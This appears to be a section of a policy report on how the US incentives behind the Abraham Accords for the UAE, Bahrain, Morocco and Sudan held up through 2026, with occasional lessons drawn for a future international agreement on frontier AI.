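The UAE had to sign the Accords before it could buy the F-35s, according to *Trump Incentives for Signing Peace Accords With Israel Could Be at Risk* (Jakes, 2020). When the administration sent the sale to Congress on November 10, 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly justified it by citing the UAE's "historic agreement" with Israel (AFP, *Pompeo confirms US sale of F-35 jets to UAE*, 2020).

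The $23 billion package included $10.4 billion for the F-35s, $2.97 billion for 18 armed drones and about $10 billion for munitions. American law protects Israel's military advantage over its neighbors, so the sale also depended to some extent on Israel not objecting. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, had historically opposed arms sales to Arab states, but it surprised many people by not opposing this one.

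Opponents in the Senate tried to block the sale with two resolutions of disapproval. On December 9 the Senate voted 50–46 and 49–47 to stop considering them, mostly along party lines, according to Ynet's *U.S. Senate backs massive arms sales to UAE after Trump veto threat*. The sale was less precarious than these margins suggest, because Trump had threatened a veto and overriding it would have taken two-thirds of both chambers. With 96 senators voting, opponents would have needed 64 votes in the Senate, and they had at most 47.

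In the *Joint Statement of Sens. Warner, Menendez and Reed on UAE Defense Sale* (2020), three leading Democrats praised the UAE for recognizing Israel but explained why they had voted to block the weapons offered in return. Any bundle whose parts need a legislature's approval runs this risk, because legislators may welcome the main commitment and still reject the incentive for it.

The UAE and the outgoing administration finalized letters of agreement on January 19, 2021, the day before Joe Biden became president. According to the *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021), these confirmed the costs, technical specifications and expected delivery dates. They did not settle how freely the UAE could use the aircraft. The Biden administration reviewed the sale, partly because of concerns about Israel's military advantage and the war in Yemen. According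 to the Century Foundation, it also worried that the UAE's Chinese 5G equipment might expose stealth technology to China, and it sought restrictions to prevent this.

In December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks. Al-Monitor's *Intel* (2021) quotes an official who cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a comparison of costs and benefits. Washington replied the next day that it was still ready to proceed. In September 2024 Reuters reported that the UAE would reopen negotiations if Trump won the coming election. The Jerusalem Post's *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US* reports that an Emirati official denied this a day later and gave the same reasons as in 2021. The Emirati embassy's page *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*, updated in 2025 or later, still lists the F-35 among sales in "various stages" of development. The sale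 seems to be dormant, with neither side having formally cancelled it.

In the invented example at the start, a concession either survived a change of government or disappeared. The F-35 sale survived, but with conditions that made it less valuable to the buyer. To guard against this, a state would have to negotiate the terms of use as well as the sale before making its own commitment.

The UAE did not reduce its relations with Israel in response. It may have cared less about the fighters than the price suggests, or other benefits may have made up for them. Biden named the UAE a "major defense partner" in 2024, a status only India had held before, and in 2025 the UAE reached an understanding on buying advanced AI chips. It has also become less clear that buying the F-35 requires normalizing relations with Israel. In September 2026 the United States approved the sale of 48 to Saudi Arabia,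 which does not recognize Israel, though CNA's *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that Congress still had to agree.

### Did the Emirati deal prevent annexation?

The reported time limit passed in January 2024 without an annexation. In early September 2025 the Israeli government was preparing to discuss one again. The UAE, which had claimed two years earlier to have no leverage, now warned that annexation would severely undermine the spirit of the Accords. *Why the UAE's intervention in West Bank carries real weight* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that Israel stepped back from the discussion. Later that month Trump told reporters that he would not allow Israel to annex the West Bank. In October he told *Time* magazine that this was because he had promised the Arab countries it would not happen. *US opposes Israeli annexation of West Bank* (Massoud, 2026) reports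 that American diplomats were still opposing annexation in September 2026 and warned that it could derail Trump's peace plan.

This record fits the view that the Emirati deal deterred Israel from annexing territory, but American opposition might have stopped annexation without it. In late June 2020 the White House was already asking Netanyahu to give something to the Palestinians if he annexed territory, such as control of another 5–10% of the West Bank. Netanyahu disliked the idea and made a counter-offer that Kushner felt unable to recommend to Trump. The Israeli defense and foreign ministers also opposed immediate annexation. July 1 passed without annexation, six weeks before the deal with the UAE. Omar Baddar, a Palestinian American analyst, argued at the time that Israel had already shelved the plan because some Democrats in Congress were threatening to cut military aid. If so, Israel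 was already unable to annex the territory when it promised the UAE that it would not.

Yet the Trump administration did not oppose annexation in principle. Kushner wrote that he and the administration were committed to it, and Friedman was among its strongest supporters. They set it aside because they preferred normalization, and Friedman concluded that "you can't do both at the same time". The Emirati offer was therefore part of the reason the United States opposed annexation in August 2020.

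The years from 2021 to 2024 are a poor test of whether Emirati pressure restrained Israel, because Biden opposed annexation anyway. September 2025 is a better test, because Trump, who had once been willing to permit annexation, was president again. Israel retreated soon after the Emirati warning, and Trump's explanation in October suggests that his promise to Arab governments mattered. But we do not know what Israel would have done if the UAE had kept quiet. A decisive test would require an American president to allow annexation while the UAE still objected, which has not happened.

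The most plausible reading is that Washington's refusal to accept annexation has directly restrained Israel, and that the Accords have given Washington a reason to refuse. If so, the UAE's influence depends on how much each US president values the Accords. That influence has also extended only to formal annexation. Otaiba conceded in 2023 that de facto annexation was happening in "a way that is not visible" and would make a two-state solution harder to reach.

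### Bahrain and the value of the payments

Bahrain announced in September 2020 that it would normalize relations with Israel, about a month after the UAE. Jakes described Bahrain as apparently the only one of the four states without a substantial incentive. The American terrorist designation that Singer identified came in December, three months after Bahrain signed. The Century Foundation attributes the decision to a fear of Iran that Bahrain shared with Israel and the UAE, and thinks Saudi Arabia most likely approved. If these reasons were enough for Bahrain, the UAE might also have joined without F-35s or a suspended annexation.

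Bahrain also benefited from Israel's suspension of annexation. Any Arab government could cite the suspension in defense of normalization, whether or not it had helped to obtain it. The UAE had also gone first and taken the worst of the criticism. Netanyahu had asked for three Arab states in return for the suspension, and Bahrain's accession helped to meet that condition. Bahrain also gave less in return, signing a short declaration while the UAE signed a full treaty. Its example suggests that later members may need little inducement of their own, but it cannot show that the Accords would have begun without any.

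The war in Gaza, which began with Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, is better evidence about what sustains the relationship. A few months before the attack, Vakil and Quilliam (2023) predicted that disagreements over Iran and the Palestinians would not derail the Accords, though they could limit cooperation between Israel and the UAE, at least in public. So far they have been right. The UAE and Bahrain kept their relations with Israel through the war, and in November 2026 the ambassadors of all three countries attended a forum in Congress on the Accords.

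Military cooperation between Israel and the UAE deepened after the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. Israel sent the UAE Iron Dome missile defense systems with Israeli personnel. The former American ambassador Daniel Shapiro told a House committee in July that this was the system's first deployment outside Israel or the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Congress hosts first forum with Abraham Accords envoys*. The UAE had thus obtained advanced military protection through the Accords, though from Israel rather than the United States. Breaking off relations would put that protection at risk, which gives the UAE a reason to stay in the Accords that the undelivered F-35s could not.

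## Morocco: US recognition of sovereignty over Western Sahara

Morocco got its main reward, US recognition of its claim to Western Sahara, twelve days before it signed anything, whereas the UAE signed before receiving its F-35s and still didn't have them six years later. President Trump granted the recognition by proclamation, President Biden left it in place, and it was still US policy in late 2026. The United States gave up very little. Most of the burden fell on the Sahrawis, the territory's indigenous people, who had no part in the bargain.

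### The dispute

Western Sahara is a desert territory on the Atlantic coast, south of Morocco. Spain, the colonial power, handed administration of the territory to Morocco and Mauritania in 1975 and left the following year, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The Polisario Front, a Sahrawi movement that wants an independent state, fought both countries. Mauritania gave up its share in 1979, and Morocco took it over. Morocco now holds about 80% of the territory, behind a long defensive wall. Algeria backs the Polisario and hosts tens of thousands of Sahrawi refugees in camps near Tindouf.

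Under a 1991 ceasefire, the Sahrawis were promised a referendum on whether to become independent or join Morocco. The United Nations sent a mission, MINURSO, to monitor the truce and prepare the vote. The referendum never took place because the two sides could not agree on who was entitled to vote. By 2000 UN officials had accepted about 86,000 voters and faced more than 130,000 appeals. In 2007 Morocco proposed autonomy instead, under which the territory would govern itself within the Moroccan state.

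The ceasefire broke down in November 2020, when Morocco carried out a military operation in a buffer zone at Guerguerat and the Polisario went back to war. Trump announced American recognition a few weeks later, so recognition did not restart the fighting.

### The exchange on paper

Trump (2020) declared in *Recognizing the Sovereignty of the Kingdom of Morocco Over the Western Sahara* that the "entire" territory is part of Morocco, including the roughly one-fifth that Morocco does not control. He called Morocco's autonomy plan "the only basis for a just and lasting solution" and an independent Sahrawi state unrealistic. He also promised to open a consulate in Dakhla, a port in the south of the territory. The proclamation is dated December 4, but the White House announced it on December 10, together with Morocco's decision to normalize relations with Israel. The proclamation was an executive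 commitment, so it needed no vote in Congress.

The proclamation does not mention Israel, so on its own it does not show that Morocco gave anything in return. The *Joint Declaration* (2020), which Morocco, Israel and the United States signed in Rabat on December 22, links the two by covering both the recognition and Morocco's new relations with Israel. The three governments agreed that each would "fully implement its commitments" and would identify further steps before the end of January. They did not say what would happen if one of them failed to do so.

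Morocco's first step was small. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Has Brokered Peace*, said that Morocco and Israel would resume "full diplomatic relations" within weeks. Instead, they reopened the liaison offices they had kept in each other's countries from 1994 to 2000. The two countries had also long cooperated on security in private. On the day of the signing, Morocco's *Statement by Royal Office* repeated the king's support for a Palestinian state alongside Israel. Morocco therefore returned to an earlier level of relations, at some political risk at home, without giving up its public position on the Palestinian question.

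### Who paid

The United States gave up no money or weapons by recognizing Morocco's claim to Western Sahara. The territory is a national cause for Morocco, and no other major power had recognized Moroccan sovereignty there outright.

The concession was easier for the United States to make partly because the loss fell on Sahrawi refugees. Reuters' *As peacekeepers leave Western Sahara, refugees yearn to end a half-century wait* (2026) describes Binina Mohamed, who is 51, as old as the conflict, and has spent her life in the Algerian camps. People in her position lost bargaining power in December 2020 without being consulted. Before then, Morocco had a reason to offer the Polisario generous terms, since a settlement was the most likely route to wide international acceptance. Afterwards, it could hope to win that acceptance from one government after another. Recognition therefore raised Morocco's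 reservation value in its separate negotiation with the Polisario and reduced what it had to concede.

Counting only the effects on the parties to a deal leaves this loss out. All three signatories could gain even if the total effect on everyone concerned was negative. Suspending the annexation at least prevented something most Palestinians opposed, though they too were absent from the talks.

An agreement on frontier AI could not easily use this kind of concession to win over its most important member, China. The territorial concession Beijing wants most concerns Taiwan, whose factories make most of the advanced chips that inspectors would have to track. Granting it would harm people whose cooperation the agreement needs.

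### Whether recognition can give Morocco title

Lawyers who object to the proclamation argue that a state cannot give away what it does not own. American recognition determines how the US government treats Western Sahara, but it does not transfer the territory to Morocco, because the United States never had any right to it. On this view, the territory's status depends mainly on its people's right to self-determination, which they have not yet had a chance to exercise. The United Nations still lists Western Sahara as a non-self-governing territory.

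*Morocco's legitimate claims to sovereignty over Sahara* argues that the Sahara belonged to Morocco before the colonial era, and that in 1975 the International Court of Justice unanimously recognized ties of allegiance between Moroccan kings and tribes in the territory. The court did find such ties with some of the tribes, but by 14 votes to 2, not unanimously. It also concluded that these ties did not amount to sovereignty over the territory and did not displace self-determination.

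Defenders of the autonomy plan argue more persuasively that self-determination does not have to mean independence. The UN General Assembly accepted in 1970 that a people may also choose integration with another state, or any other political status, provided it chooses freely. Morocco's plan would put the negotiated terms of autonomy to a vote. Defenders also make the practical argument that nobody has managed to hold the original referendum in more than thirty years, and that insisting on it may keep another generation in the refugee camps.

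The disagreement is therefore about what choice voters would have. Under the Moroccan plan they could accept or reject autonomy but could not choose independence. Western Sahara Resource Watch, a campaign group, makes this objection to the latest American proposals in *UN Security Council may endorse the occupation of Western Sahara*, arguing that they presuppose the outcome of a process meant to let the Sahrawis decide. A vote on autonomy would also reopen the argument about who may vote, which stopped the first referendum. The practical case seems a reasonable ground for negotiating over autonomy, but it is a much weaker ground for declaring Morocco sovereign before any negotiation has succeeded.

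### Two promises in one proclamation

Biden took office six weeks after the announcement. In February 2021, 27 senators from both parties urged him to reverse the recognition. He did not, but his State Department called the autonomy plan serious, credible and realistic, and "one potential approach", whereas Trump had called it the only basis for a solution.

The Biden administration never opened the consulate. The North Africa Post's *US to provide consular services in Laayoune in November, a première* (October 2026) reported that American officials would offer consular services in Laayoune, the territory's largest city, for the first time. The US consulate in Casablanca organized this outreach visit to help American citizens with passports and notarized documents.

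Recognition and the consulate are useful to compare because Trump promised both to Morocco in the same document and on the same authority. Recognition was complete as soon as he signed it, so it stayed in force without any action by his successor. The consulate still required a building, staff and money, and it lapsed when the next administration did nothing. Like the consulate, the F-35 sale needed further American decisions, in its case over several years, and each official involved could add conditions.

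Executive commitments that take effect at once and need no upkeep may thus be less fragile than in the invented example at the start of this report. Few of the side-payments proposed for an AI agreement meet both conditions. For instance, someone has to keep providing supervised access to chips.

### Why no president reversed it

Leaving the recognition in place was easy, and Biden also had reasons not to reverse it. Morocco is an old military partner of the United States. If Washington had withdrawn its recognition, Morocco could have argued that the joint declaration no longer bound it and closed the Israeli office in Rabat. Biden supported the Accords and would have taken the blame. The declaration thus worked somewhat like an enforcement linkage, although its text did not include one. The evidence for this is circumstantial because the administration never fully explained its choice publicly.

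Lobbying probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. Morocco has paid lobbyists in Washington for decades to promote its claim. Algeria has also employed lobbyists, on a smaller scale. The senators' letter shows that the opposing case had influential supporters.

Other governments' endorsements came too late to explain Biden's decision in 2021, but they have since made reversal harder, because a president who revoked recognition now would be breaking with several allies rather than rejoining them, as Biden would have been. Spain called Morocco's autonomy plan the most serious, realistic and credible basis for a settlement in March 2022. Israel recognized Moroccan sovereignty in July 2023. France followed in July 2024, when President Macron said the territory's present and future lay under Moroccan sovereignty, and Britain endorsed the autonomy plan in June 2025. In September 2026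 Peru decided to open a consulate in Dakhla, according to Le Matin's *Sahara marocain : le Pérou décide d’ouvrir un consulat à Dakhla* (2026).

American recognition probably made it easier for European governments to give way, but it was not the only reason they did. Morocco can also apply considerable pressure itself. Spain changed its position after a year-long quarrel with Morocco. Spain had admitted the Polisario's leader, Brahim Ghali, to a hospital, and thousands of migrants then crossed into the Spanish city of Ceuta while Moroccan border guards stood aside.

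The record also covers only two changes of president, from Trump to Biden and back. Biden disliked how Trump had made the deal but wanted to keep its result, and Trump returned to office in January 2025. Nobody knows what would happen to the recognition under a president who did not value the Accords.

### What Morocco held back

Once the United States had granted recognition, it had little left to withhold if Morocco moved slowly on ties with Israel. Those ties grew quickly where both sides wanted them to. Israel's defense minister signed a memorandum on military cooperation in Rabat in November 2021, and Royal Air Maroc began scheduled flights from Casablanca to Tel Aviv in March 2022, but the two countries did not open embassies.

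The Levant Files' *Israel and Morocco Agree to Open Embassies* (2026) cites a January 2023 Axios report that Moroccan officials asked Israel to recognize their claim to Western Sahara whenever it proposed upgrading the two countries' liaison offices. The United States had already recognized the claim in exchange for what its own fact sheet called "full diplomatic relations" between Morocco and Israel. Israel recognized it in July 2023, but there were still no embassies when the war in Gaza began three months later. Protests in Morocco then made an upgrade politically awkward. Royal Air Maroc suspended its flights to Israel, but defense and intelligence cooperation continued, and in March 2024 Morocco used its channels to Israel to send 40 tonnes of aid to Gaza by land.

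Morocco and Israel agreed to open embassies and exchange ambassadors, both for the first time, only on September 16, 2026, almost six years after the original deal, and they set no date for appointing the ambassadors. Al-Monitor's *Israel, Morocco agree to exchange ambassadors, open embassies* (2026) reports that they also agreed to restore direct flights by the end of the year and to finish agreements on investment and double taxation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Maroc-Israël : sous l'égide de Washington, les relations passent au rang d'ambassades* (2026) emphasizes that the United States and Israel reaffirmed their recognition of Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in the same declaration. It is not clear that Morocco made this a formal condition, but its claim had again advanced at the same time as its relations with Israel.

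Morocco's record can also be read more charitably, since the joint declaration set no deadline for embassies and Morocco kept its liaison office open throughout a war that made any contact with Israel unpopular. A partial commitment that survives such a war may be more valuable than a full one that collapses. Still, the sequence suggests that a state given its full reward at the start will carry out the easy parts of its commitment and may demand more for the rest. This would be a serious problem for an AI agreement, because the limit would depend on the hard parts, such as admitting inspectors. One remedy, based on the climate model by Kerr, Lippert and Lou, is to grant the reward only after the recipient has taken a step that is hard to undo.

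### From recognition to the end of the UN mission

Under Trump's second administration, the United States took its position to the UN Security Council. On October 31, 2025, the Council adopted Resolution 2797 by 11 votes to none, with Russia, China and Pakistan abstaining and Algeria not voting. The resolution made Morocco's autonomy plan the basis for negotiations and did not mention a referendum. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes it as backing Morocco's claim. The resolution was a major diplomatic gain for Morocco, but it still called for a mutually acceptable solution that provides for self-determination, and it did not declare Morocco sovereign over Western Sahara.

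A year of closed talks followed. According to Faouzi (2026), in *Guterres UN Report Reveals Transition Council Plan*, the UN's report on the talks describes a proposed transitional council that would lead the territory toward autonomy. The United States then tried to go further with a draft resolution in October 2026. It would have closed MINURSO on April 30, 2027, replaced it with a political mission that no longer prepared for a referendum, and affirmed that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was "the only feasible solution", a phrase taken almost directly from Trump's 2020 proclamation.

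On October 30 the American draft won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the existing mission for a year. The proposal needed nine votes and got three, with the United States voting against it and the other 11 members abstaining. MINURSO's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

Both sides welcomed the outcome. The Polisario's UN representative thanked Russia for the veto, while the Moroccan palace declared the UN process suspended and said the dispute should leave the Council's agenda. Morocco has the better claim to have won. Africa Confidential's *UN exit from Western Sahara hands Morocco a strategic prize* (2026) points out that the referendum framework, which the Polisario and Algeria had defended since 1991, disappeared along with the mission. Much less has changed legally. allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission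 Ends* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the Sahrawis' right to self-determination. His envoy, Staffan de Mistura, remains in his post, and the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has promised to keep working with him. In mid-November Waltz also restated American recognition of Moroccan sovereignty.

### The damage to the dispute and to relations with Algeria

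Algeria broke off diplomatic relations with Morocco in August 2021, citing Morocco's closer ties with Israel, alleged spying and alleged support for Algerian separatists. Two months later it stopped sending gas through the pipeline that crosses Morocco to Spain. The two countries had been rivals for decades, and their land border had been closed since 1994. The 2020 bargain made relations worse by bringing Israeli military cooperation to Algeria's border and convincing Algeria that the United States had taken a side, and they have not recovered. When Spain and France moved toward Morocco's position, Algeria responded by suspending a friendship treaty with Spain and withdrawing its ambassador from Paris.

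A low-level war continues in the territory. An analysis by Hassane Koné of the Institute for Security Studies, published by allAfrica (2026), lists three incidents in 2026. In May, Polisario rockets injured two civilians in the town of Smara. In June, a drone strike attributed to the Moroccan army killed a Polisario commander. In November, another reported Moroccan drone strike hit a Mauritanian vehicle and killed one of the two people in it. On November 10, Ghali declared a general mobilization.

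Morocco has said it will keep to the ceasefire (Eljechtimi, 2026, *Morocco says it will uphold Western Sahara ceasefire after UN mission ends*). Koné thinks direct battles are unlikely because the Polisario is much weaker than Morocco, and expects guerrilla attacks on buildings or infrastructure instead. A greater danger is that Morocco finds Algerian equipment in Polisario hands and the two countries' armies clash along the 42-kilometer border between Algeria and Western Sahara, where no UN observers are left to establish who fired first.

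## Sudan: removal from the US terrorism list

Sudan is the only one of the four Arab states that never opened formal relations with Israel. It got what it most wanted, removal from the US terrorism list, and like Morocco it kept its reward after Trump left office. But the government that promised normalization in October 2020 fell to a military coup a year later, and in 2023 the generals behind the coup went to war with each other.

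### What the listing cost Sudan

The United States put Sudan on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1993, when Omar al-Bashir's government was sheltering Osama bin Laden. Bashir had taken power in a coup four years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Sudan's Removal from the State Sponsors of Terrorism List* (2020) describes four kinds of restriction that came with the listing: limits on American aid, a ban on arms sales, controls on exports with possible military uses, and a prohibition on US support for Sudan in bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

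By 2019 the prohibition on US support probably did the most damage, because Sudan could not pay its foreign debts. According to the World Bank (2021), unpaid loans had cut the country off from the bank's financing for nearly three decades. Debt relief could have restored access, but Sudan had little hope of it while US law barred the United States, the largest shareholder in the World Bank and the IMF, from supporting it. Foreign banks also avoided the country, even though Washington had lifted some other sanctions in 2017.

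The listing was only one of the reasons for Sudan's poverty. The country's economy shrank from $66 billion in 2011 to $33 billion in 2019, after South Sudan became independent and took most of the oil. Delisting would not bring the oil back, but it was one of the few improvements that new leaders could hope to get quickly.

Those leaders came to power after mass protests, which led the army to remove Bashir in April 2019. Civilians and generals agreed that August to share power. Abdalla Hamdok, a civilian economist, became prime minister. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, chaired the Sovereignty Council, a collective head of state. His deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Hamdok made delisting a top priority, arguing that Bashir's regime, not the Sudanese people, had sponsored terrorism. The matter was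 urgent because, by late 2020, more than 9.6 million Sudanese were severely short of food.

### The bargain over terrorism victims

Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, killing more than 200 people, and attacked the warship USS Cole in 2000. Victims sued Sudan in American courts, arguing that its support for bin Laden had been important to the embassy bombings. They won about $10.2 billion (Bettauer 2023, *The United States Settles Claims Against Sudan*). They were unlikely to collect it because no frozen Sudanese assets remained in the United States, but the judgments would have put any money Sudan later moved there at risk of seizure.

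Sudan denied involvement but negotiated compensation in a bargain unrelated to Israel. It paid more than $72 million to families of the Cole victims in early 2020 and later agreed to pay another $335 million, mainly for the embassy bombings. That was about 3% of what the courts had awarded, but about 1% of Sudan's annual output. Pompeo (2020), in *Enactment of Legal Peace Legislation to Restore Sudan's Sovereign Immunities*, called the compensation a top priority of his department.

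Sudan wanted delisting and protection from further lawsuits before it gave up the money, and the United States wanted the money before it acted. They solved this with an escrow account, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides have met agreed conditions. Sudan made its deposit on October 22, 2020, and could take the money back if Congress failed to restore its legal immunity within a year. Bettauer infers that delisting was another condition. The UAE and Israel had no such protection when they relied on American and Moroccan promises. Escrow works best for money, because governments cannot deposit diplomatic relations or a promise not to train an AI system with a third party.

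The US government can settle its own citizens' claims against another state, but many of the victims were foreigners, and only an act of Congress could stop their lawsuits. The Trump administration's deal paid naturalized citizens about 90% less than citizens born in the United States, according to two leading Democratic senators whom Bettauer quotes. Congress added $150 million to close the gap.

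The resulting Sudan Claims Resolution Act became law on December 27, 2020. It restored Sudan's immunity from most terrorism lawsuits but let lawsuits over the September 11 attacks continue. To make up for this exception, Sudan was to get $700 million in American aid and more than $200 million in loans, according to Axios' *Trump grants immunity over 1998 U.S. Embassy bombings in Sudan deal* (2020). The Taipei Times (2020) lists a further $120 million toward Sudan's debt to the IMF.

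The United States confirmed on March 31, 2021, that it had received the $335 million, and American victims have since been paid. Sudan had to set up a commission where foreign victims could apply for awards of $800,000 for a death and $400,000 for an injury. When Bettauer wrote, neither government had released any information about the commission.

### How Israel entered the deal

Burhan began talks with Israel well before the victims' settlement was complete, meeting Netanyahu secretly in Uganda in February 2020. Emirati officials arranged the meeting and left Hamdok out, according to the historian Bayan Abubakr in *The Abraham Accords and Sudan's Global Counterrevolution* (2025), published by MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. Hamdok later urged Washington to keep delisting separate from normalization, because a transitional government had no authority to decide on normalization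 for the Sudanese.

On October 19 Trump announced that he would delist Sudan once it deposited the $335 million. Sudan did so three days later. On October 23 Trump held a call with Netanyahu, Hamdok and Burhan, and Sudan announced that it would normalize relations with Israel. Trump sent Congress the required certification on October 26, which started a 45-day review. Congress did not block the decision, and the review ended on December 10, according to Akin Gump's *United States Rescinds Designation of Sudan as State Sponsor of Terrorism*. The removal took effect on December 14.

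Formally, Sudan did not have to normalize relations with Israel to be delisted. The White House statement on delisting cites the compensation for victims and does not mention normalization. When the removal took effect, Pompeo credited Sudan's civilian-led government with meeting the legal criteria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Removes Sudan from State Sponsors of Terrorism List*. In practice, Sudan and Israel treated delisting and normalization as one bargain. Axios reported that Sudanese officials threatened to jeopardize normalization if Congress did not pass the immunity law, and that Israel lobbied senators from both parties to pass it.

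The linkage with Sudan differed from the one with Morocco. Trump gave Morocco something it had no prospect of getting on its own merits any time soon. Sudan already had a separate route to delisting, through the victims' settlement, and American officials had for years described it as broadly cooperative against terrorism. To use invented numbers, if delisting was worth 10 to the Sudanese government, compensation −2 and normalization −3, the compensation bargain alone would have left it with 8. Adding normalization reduced this to 5, still far better than the 0 it would get by refusing. Washington was adding an issue for its own benefit, as Sebenius described, and it had plenty of room to do so because Sudan needed delisting.

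The same numbers help explain why Sudan's consent was shallow. Once the United States had delisted it, Sudan had gained its 10 and had already lost the 2. Carrying out normalization would have brought no further gain and the remaining loss of 3.

The example leaves out some extra benefits of normalization. The US aid agency announced a $20 million wheat purchase, as part of a broader commitment with Israel and the UAE. The UAE sent more than half a billion dollars of aid a week after the announcement, according to Abubakr.

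### Civilians and generals

The generals were more enthusiastic about relations with Israel than the prime minister was. Burhan had opened the talks, and Hemedti said publicly that Sudan needed Israel to prosper. Hamdok's objection was mostly about who had the authority to decide, and he did not reject relations in principle. The country had no parliament to settle the matter. Protesters marched against the decision.

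The civilians did not all agree with Hamdok that the transitional government lacked the authority to approve normalization. Two months after he made that argument, his justice minister, Nasredeen Abdulbari, said that the cabinet and the Sovereignty Council could approve it together. On January 6, 2021, Abdulbari signed the general Abraham Accords Declaration in Khartoum during a visit by Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary. Africanews' *United States signs $1.2bn loan deal with Sudan* (2021) quotes him welcoming "the beginning of diplomatic relations" between Israel and countries in the region. In April the government repealed a 1958 law that had banned ties with Israel.

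The generals therefore began the process, but civilian ministers signed the documents. They had an obvious reason to sign, which was a loan that would clear Sudan's debts to the World Bank. The acting finance minister, Hiba Ahmed, signed a memorandum for the loan with Mnuchin on the same day.

### From a one-day loan to debt relief

The loan cost the United States very little. The Treasury lent Sudan $1.15 billion in March 2021 to pay its World Bank arrears. Once the arrears were paid, the World Bank approved new financing, which Sudan used to repay the Treasury. The agreement called for all of these steps to happen on the same day. No American taxpayers' money was involved, according to Arab News' *US goes ahead with $1.15bn for Sudan reforms* (2021).

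The Biden administration carried out this part of Trump's deal without the delays that the F-35s faced. Its low cost fits Kapstein's finding about which side-payments last, and Biden also wanted Sudan's civilians to succeed. Mnuchin had also attached economic conditions. Reuters reported in January that the loan would go ahead only after Sudan met terms agreed with the Treasury and the World Bank.

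Britain made a similar loan to clear Sudan's arrears at the African Development Bank in May, and France did the same for the IMF in June. Neither country had made normalization with Israel a condition, so Sudan needed Washington less for the loan than for the end of the listing.

With the arrears gone, Sudan could enter the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative, a joint program of the World Bank and the IMF. A country first reaches a "decision point", when it qualifies for relief and gets some help with its payments. It receives full relief only at a later "completion point", after further reforms. Sudan reached the decision point on June 29, 2021. According to *Joint Statement on Sudan by David Malpass and Kristalina Georgieva* (2021), Sudan's case was the largest in the program's history, more than three times the size of the next largest.

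According to the World Bank's *Sudan to Receive Debt Relief Under the HIPC Initiative* (2021), Sudan owed $56.2 billion in present value, which counts future payments at what they are worth today. Traditional debt relief would reduce this to $30.9 billion, and the HIPC program would take off another $23.3 billion, leaving $7.6 billion. Extra relief from individual lenders would bring this down to about $6 billion. But Sudan would get nearly all of this relief only at the completion point, about three years later, while the required reforms were already making life harder. The World Bank and other donors provided $820 million for cash payments to families to soften the effect.

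### Did the deal strengthen the military?

On October 25, 2021, less than four months after the decision point, the army and the RSF detained Hamdok and dissolved his government. Abubakr argues that the Accords prepared the way for the coup by treating the generals as the people who could deliver normalization, pushing civilians aside, and reducing the revolution's aims to a trade for aid and investment. The secret meeting in Uganda supports this argument, since it gave Burhan a direct relationship with a foreign leader without his prime minister's involvement.

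According to the Century Foundation, Sudanese officers reportedly met Israeli officials in Tel Aviv a few weeks before the coup, and Israeli officials visited Sudan a few days after it. The Biden administration later sent an envoy to Israel, presumably to ask it to encourage civilian rule. The administration seems to have believed that Israel had some influence over the generals, although this does not mean that Israel wanted the coup. The Foundation also reports that critics of the deal objected to making the rewards depend on Israel, not to the rewards themselves.

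There is a good case that the coup would have happened anyway. The generals had overthrown Bashir and, in June 2019, killed protesters at a sit-in, before anyone had offered them normalization. They controlled companies, land and much of the gold trade, and by Abubakr's own account they accepted power-sharing only on condition that they kept these interests. Protest groups wanted to put the army's businesses under the finance ministry, and the generals were due to hand the chair of the Sovereignty Council to a civilian. Each of these prospects gave them a stronger motive for a coup than anything in the Accords.

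The civilians also wanted delisting themselves. Gavin (2020), in *Removing Sudan from the State Sponsors of Terrorism List*, notes that it had been a priority of the new government since the uprising and calls it a most welcome step. Earlier debt relief would have strengthened Hamdok's ministers. According to a New Hampshire Public Radio (2021) report on the January signing, the United States was already trying to strengthen the shaky new government. Normalization probably made the generals more confident that they would have friends abroad, though it did not protect them from punishment, and it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the coup.

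The link to the war is weaker still. Fighting broke out on April 15, 2023, between Burhan's army and Hemedti's RSF, both of which had supported normalization. Years before the Accords, the RSF had grown rich and largely independent through gold and supplying fighters for the war in Yemen. The UAE had helped the RSF do so and had also promoted normalization, but these were separate policies.

### What Washington could take back

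The coup affected Sudan's rewards very unevenly.

| What Sudan was offered | Form | After the 2021 coup |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the terrorism list | Executive decision that Congress could have blocked | Stayed in force |
| Immunity from most terrorism lawsuits | Act of Congress | Stayed in force |
| Clearance of World Bank arrears | $1.15 billion loan, repaid at once | Already complete |
| US aid | $700 million approved by Congress | Paused |
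| Debt relief | About $50 billion, mostly due after further reforms | Suspended |

Whether the United States had finished delivering a concession mattered more than whether Congress had approved it. US aid stopped after the coup even though Congress had approved it, while Sudan's removal from the terrorism list, an executive decision, survived. Putting Sudan back on the list would have required a finding that its government supported international terrorism, and a coup is not evidence of that. US recognition of Morocco's claim to Western Sahara lasted for a similar reason.

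Only future payments could still give Sudan a reason to finish the normalization deal with Israel, and Washington suspended them after the coup. It had good reason to do so, but it could not use the same money to reward normalization while withholding it to punish the army for seizing power.

Even so, planning for a final agreement continued, and according to the Middle East Institute, Israel and Sudan expected to sign it in Washington in 2023. Then war began in Sudan, followed six months later by the war in Gaza. The institute also reports that Sudan moved closer to Iran, Israel's main enemy. The coup and the wars explain why the agreement stalled when it did, but normalization had been unpopular from the start, and nobody can say whether an elected Sudanese government would have completed it.

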